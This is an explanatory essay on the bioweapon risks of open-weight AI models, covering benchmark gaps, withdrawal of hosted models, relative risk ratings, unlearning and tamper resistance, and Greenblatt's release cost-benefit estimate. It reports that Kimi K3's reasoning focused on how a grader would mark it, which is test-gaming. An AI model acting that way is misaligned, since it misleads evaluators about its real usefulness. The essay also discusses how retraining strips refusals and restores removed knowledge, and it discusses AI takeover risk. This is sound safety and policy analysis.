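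Two of the four open models beat both hosted models on the first two tests, but all four are far behind on Amazon's unpublished tasks and on science. Developers can tune a model for well-known tests, so the unpublished tasks may be a better guide to ordinary work. Amazon ran most of these tests itself and had a product to promote, but not all of the results it published favor Ergo. The comparison also leaves out Anthropic's more capable Fable 5.2, so the real gap is wider.

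None of these four tests measures knowledge of pathogens, and the evidence on biology concerns slightly older models. LatchBio, a biology software company, reports in *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3* that Kimi K3, from July 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on tasks in drug development and biological data analysis. Opus 4.6 came out in February, so the lag was about five months. LatchBio also noticed that much of K3's reasoning was about how a grader might mark its answers, which suggests that its test scores may overstate its usefulness. In April, SecureBio found that hosted GPT-5.5 ranked at or near the top of the leading open and hosted models on its written biology tests.

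Open models trail the best hosted models but can still be strong at biology. Reflection gave 13 open-weight models difficult biology research questions that require rare expertise. Kimi K3 scored highest at 47.9 percent and Beam scored 37.9 percent, while the reference score for biologists with doctorates was 14 percent. K3.1 Pro, Ergo and Mistral Large 4 were not among the 13. K3.1 Pro probably does at least as well as K3, since it is the same model with more training, but there is less basis for guessing about the other two.

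Hacking is the only dangerous ability for which K3.1 Pro has been directly tested. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the model performed about as well on three simulated networks as Anthropic's Mythos 5, from June. It did so even though Moonshot had deliberately reduced the model's hacking ability before release, as AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports.

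Developers have said less about biology at launch. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes Moonshot's announcement as mostly a list of test gains, with a frank section on how the company measured and reduced hacking ability. Amazon's Ergo announcement concentrates on software and business tasks. Reflection published far more about Beam, including its biology scores and a small trial with novices. A company that releases weights should disclose at least that much, because outsiders cannot ask it to fix the model afterwards.

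### Does withdrawing a hosted model only move dangerous users?

If open models are only months behind hosted ones, withdrawing a hosted model might just send dangerous users to an open one. This is likely for a user who knows where to find an open model, can run it or find a company that hosts it, and gets about equally good help from it. The scientists in the chikungunya case would have lost little from a withdrawal, because their software already sent refused requests to a competitor's model.

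Withdrawal could even increase the risk from such users, because they would move from a monitored service to a private copy. Keeping a hosted model on the market may therefore be safer than withdrawing it if its safeguards stop most attackers.

The argument fails if the hosted model is much better than downloadable ones at the step the attacker can't manage alone, and Amazon's science scores suggest that such differences still exist. It also fails for people who wouldn't switch to a downloadable model. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, novices with a chatbot often did worse than the chatbot alone, so some people who can't get good answers from a hosted model would probably struggle with a downloaded one too.

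Many attackers would have a substitute that is worse but still useful. The formula for the harm a withdrawal averts counts only users with no equally good substitute, and does not account for these weaker substitutes. Suppose an attacker has a 0.1 percent chance of success without AI, 0.16 percent with an open model and 0.2 percent with a hosted one. Withdrawing the hosted model would lower the chance to 0.16 percent, removing 40 percent of the risk that AI had added.

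Withdrawing a hosted model helps most when it is well ahead of open models and its safeguards have failed. If its safeguards work, an attacker already gets more help from an open model. The benefit is also temporary, because open models may reach the same level within months. AISI treats the lag between hosted and open models as advance notice of when dangerous abilities will be available without a hosted provider's safeguards. In July 2026, it estimated the lag in hacking ability at four to seven months. If the lag in biology is similar, governments would have perhaps half a year after a dangerous ability is found in a hosted model to prepare for an open model with the same ability.

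### Judging a model against other open models

The substitution argument can also justify releasing a new open model, since attackers already have others. Reflection used this reasoning when it rated Beam's risk as "Limited" in both biology and chemistry, meaning that Beam did not materially change the threat compared with similar open-weight models. Reflection's small uplift study compared Beam with Kimi K3 for the same reason.

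The rating is reasonable by Reflection's standard, even though Beam ranked first of the 13 models on the test about human pathogens. Beam scored 61 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 60.7 percent, so an attacker would gain almost nothing on that measure by switching from GLM-5.2 to Beam.

That standard doesn't measure whether the models are dangerous as a group. All 13 beat the expert benchmark on the same test. If the existing models already gave attackers serious help, a new one could give just as much and still be rated "Limited". Banning Beam alone would have achieved little, but the same would be true of any other leading model, and together they might add a great deal of risk.

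Each release also raises the baseline for the next model, so small increases in risk can add up without any of them counting as material. Each developer could truthfully say that its model was hardly more dangerous than the last one.

A regulator could avoid this by also comparing each model with a fixed baseline. Anthropic does this for its higher weapons threshold, which it measures against the AI of 2023. For open models, both comparisons should use a copy with its refusals removed, because an attacker can make such a copy.

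### Can developers remove the knowledge for good?

An open-weight model would be much safer if it lacked dangerous knowledge and attackers could not easily restore that knowledge. Reflection screened Beam's training data for harmful content, including sexual material and personal information, but says its future models will add filters for individual harms. This suggests that Reflection did not specifically filter out weapons-related biology for Beam.

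Attempts to remove knowledge from a finished model have mostly failed. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that attackers have consistently undone the best methods within dozens of retraining steps. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

*Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (Proud and Fram, 2026), by two Reflection researchers, reached a similar conclusion. They tested several methods on public models with up to 8 billion parameters, using harmless stand-ins for weapons knowledge, such as capital cities and the programming language Perl. No method met all three of their requirements: removing one ability, leaving related abilities intact and surviving an attack.

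In one experiment, two models refused all 159 geography questions. But when the correct answer appeared in a list of options, they picked it about 91 percent of the time, compared with 96 percent for an unaltered model. One weakness of the comparison is that a smaller model had proposed the options, and its most frequent suggestion was right about as often. Still, the experiment shows why a refusal is poor evidence that a model has forgotten something.

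When the researchers edited every layer of a model to remove a skill, the share of Perl problems it solved fell from 46 to 11 percent within six training steps, so it was hard to stop before damaging other skills. Editing a single layer was easier to control, but retraining on a handful of examples restored at least half of the lost performance. Small edits could also vanish when the researchers saved the model in the less precise number format that developers commonly use for release. A regulator should therefore test the exact file that the public will download.

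*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) reports that its method prevented a model with 7 billion parameters from relearning biosecurity knowledge when the researchers retrained it on the material they had removed. But an attacker can use an attack the developer did not prepare for. Proud and Fram found that training a model to resist one attack on its refusals did not protect it against another.

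*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) constructs mathematical examples in which a model contains no information about the removed data, by a standard measure, yet recovers the removed ability in a single training step. A guarantee of tamper resistance must therefore cover how fast the model can learn as well as what information it contains at release.

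The most promising approach starts during the model's initial training. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) describes an experiment by two researchers at the Swiss university EPFL, who used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They removed the fifth of the training text most related to medicine, as in ordinary filtering. Then, once every 50 training steps, they used some of the removed text to push the model towards worse predictions about medicine.

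Researchers testing a new method measured how much medical text an attacker would need to bring a model back to the level of an unfiltered one. For their largest model, with about 1 billion parameters, the attacker needed 0.10 million tokens (words or pieces of words) after filtering alone and 2.09 million after the new method. The advantage grew with model size, from about 3 times for the smallest model to about 20 times for the largest. The model lost little general ability but became worse at biology, the subject closest to medicine.

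Two million tokens is still only the length of fifteen or twenty books, about 0.01 percent of the model's original training text. An attacker who had suitable texts could easily do that much training. Texts on making weapons are harder to find than medical papers, which helps the defender. But nobody knows whether the advantage would keep growing in a commercial model such as Beam, which has about 500 times as many parameters as the largest model in the experiment.

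Specialised biological models have the same weakness. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* describes research showing that harmful knowledge can persist in open models trained on DNA and protein sequences, even after developers filter dangerous pathogens out of the training data, and that common techniques can recover that knowledge.

### Should developers release such models at all?

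Open weights let a hospital keep patient data on its own computers and let companies adapt a model to their own work. Researchers can also study the inside of the model instead of relying on what its developer reveals. Reflection argues that this makes AI safer, because more people can look for faults. But a fault that helps someone make a weapon stays in every copy. Teran writes in *AIxBio Horizon Scan Winter 2025-2026* that safeguards on open models are unlikely to be strong enough to prevent misuse.

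In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt considered models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. He estimated that releasing their weights would cause about 100,000 deaths a year on average across possible outcomes, mostly because of a small chance of a pandemic. He thought release would raise the yearly chance of a pandemic as lethal as COVID-19, which he says killed about 30 million people, by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points.

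A chance of exactly 0.1 percent would mean 30,000 deaths a year, so Greenblatt's total requires a chance of around 0.3 percent or some deadlier pandemics. He stresses that the estimate is very uncertain, because it depends on how many competent people would attempt an attack. He also assumes that hosted models have good safeguards.

He valued these deaths at 100 billion to 1 trillion dollars a year and doubted that the ordinary economic benefits of open weights are that large. He still thought release was probably worth it on balance, because open models help outside researchers work on the risk of advanced AI systems escaping human control, which he considers a much greater danger. He put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30 percent.

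If a takeover killed all 8 billion people, lowering its probability by only about 0.00125 percentage points (100,000 ÷ 8 billion) would prevent 100,000 expected deaths. The conclusion therefore depends almost entirely on whether open models reduce the risk of a takeover at all. Greenblatt acknowledges that they might increase it by helping more people advance AI. Someone who thinks a takeover is very unlikely, or that open models make one more likely, should conclude from the same estimate of deaths that release does more harm than good.

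Greenblatt did not campaign for release, because he thought it would kill many people for an uncertain benefit. He also advised people worried about a takeover not to campaign against it. Some of them want to oppose early releases to set a precedent for more dangerous models, but he thought the political fight would not be worth it. He expected release to become harmful once models could greatly speed up AI research, copy themselves and survive without human help, or significantly speed up the development of new biological weapons.

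One reader replied that safety researchers had mostly worked with small open models and hardly used the largest ones. If so, developers could reduce the risk by releasing only small models and still keep most of the research benefit. Greenblatt agreed that the benefit was uncertain but expected researchers to use bigger models over time. Another reader pointed out that terrorists already ignore many simple ways to cause mass harm, which suggests that few people would attempt a biological attack. Greenblatt answered that the probabilities in his estimate were low enough that even a few slightly competent attempts would support them.

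The question is more urgent now than when Greenblatt wrote his essay. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 prompted it, and by July 2026 Kimi K3 had roughly matched the later Opus 4.6 on LatchBio's biology tasks. If a model could help amateurs, Greenblatt wanted the company releasing it to test it properly, filter virology out of its training data and support stricter screening of DNA orders. He guessed that filtering or removing the knowledge might cut the risk by a factor of two or three. He thought better screening, with serious checks on customers, could eliminate most of the risk from amateurs, whichever model they had used.
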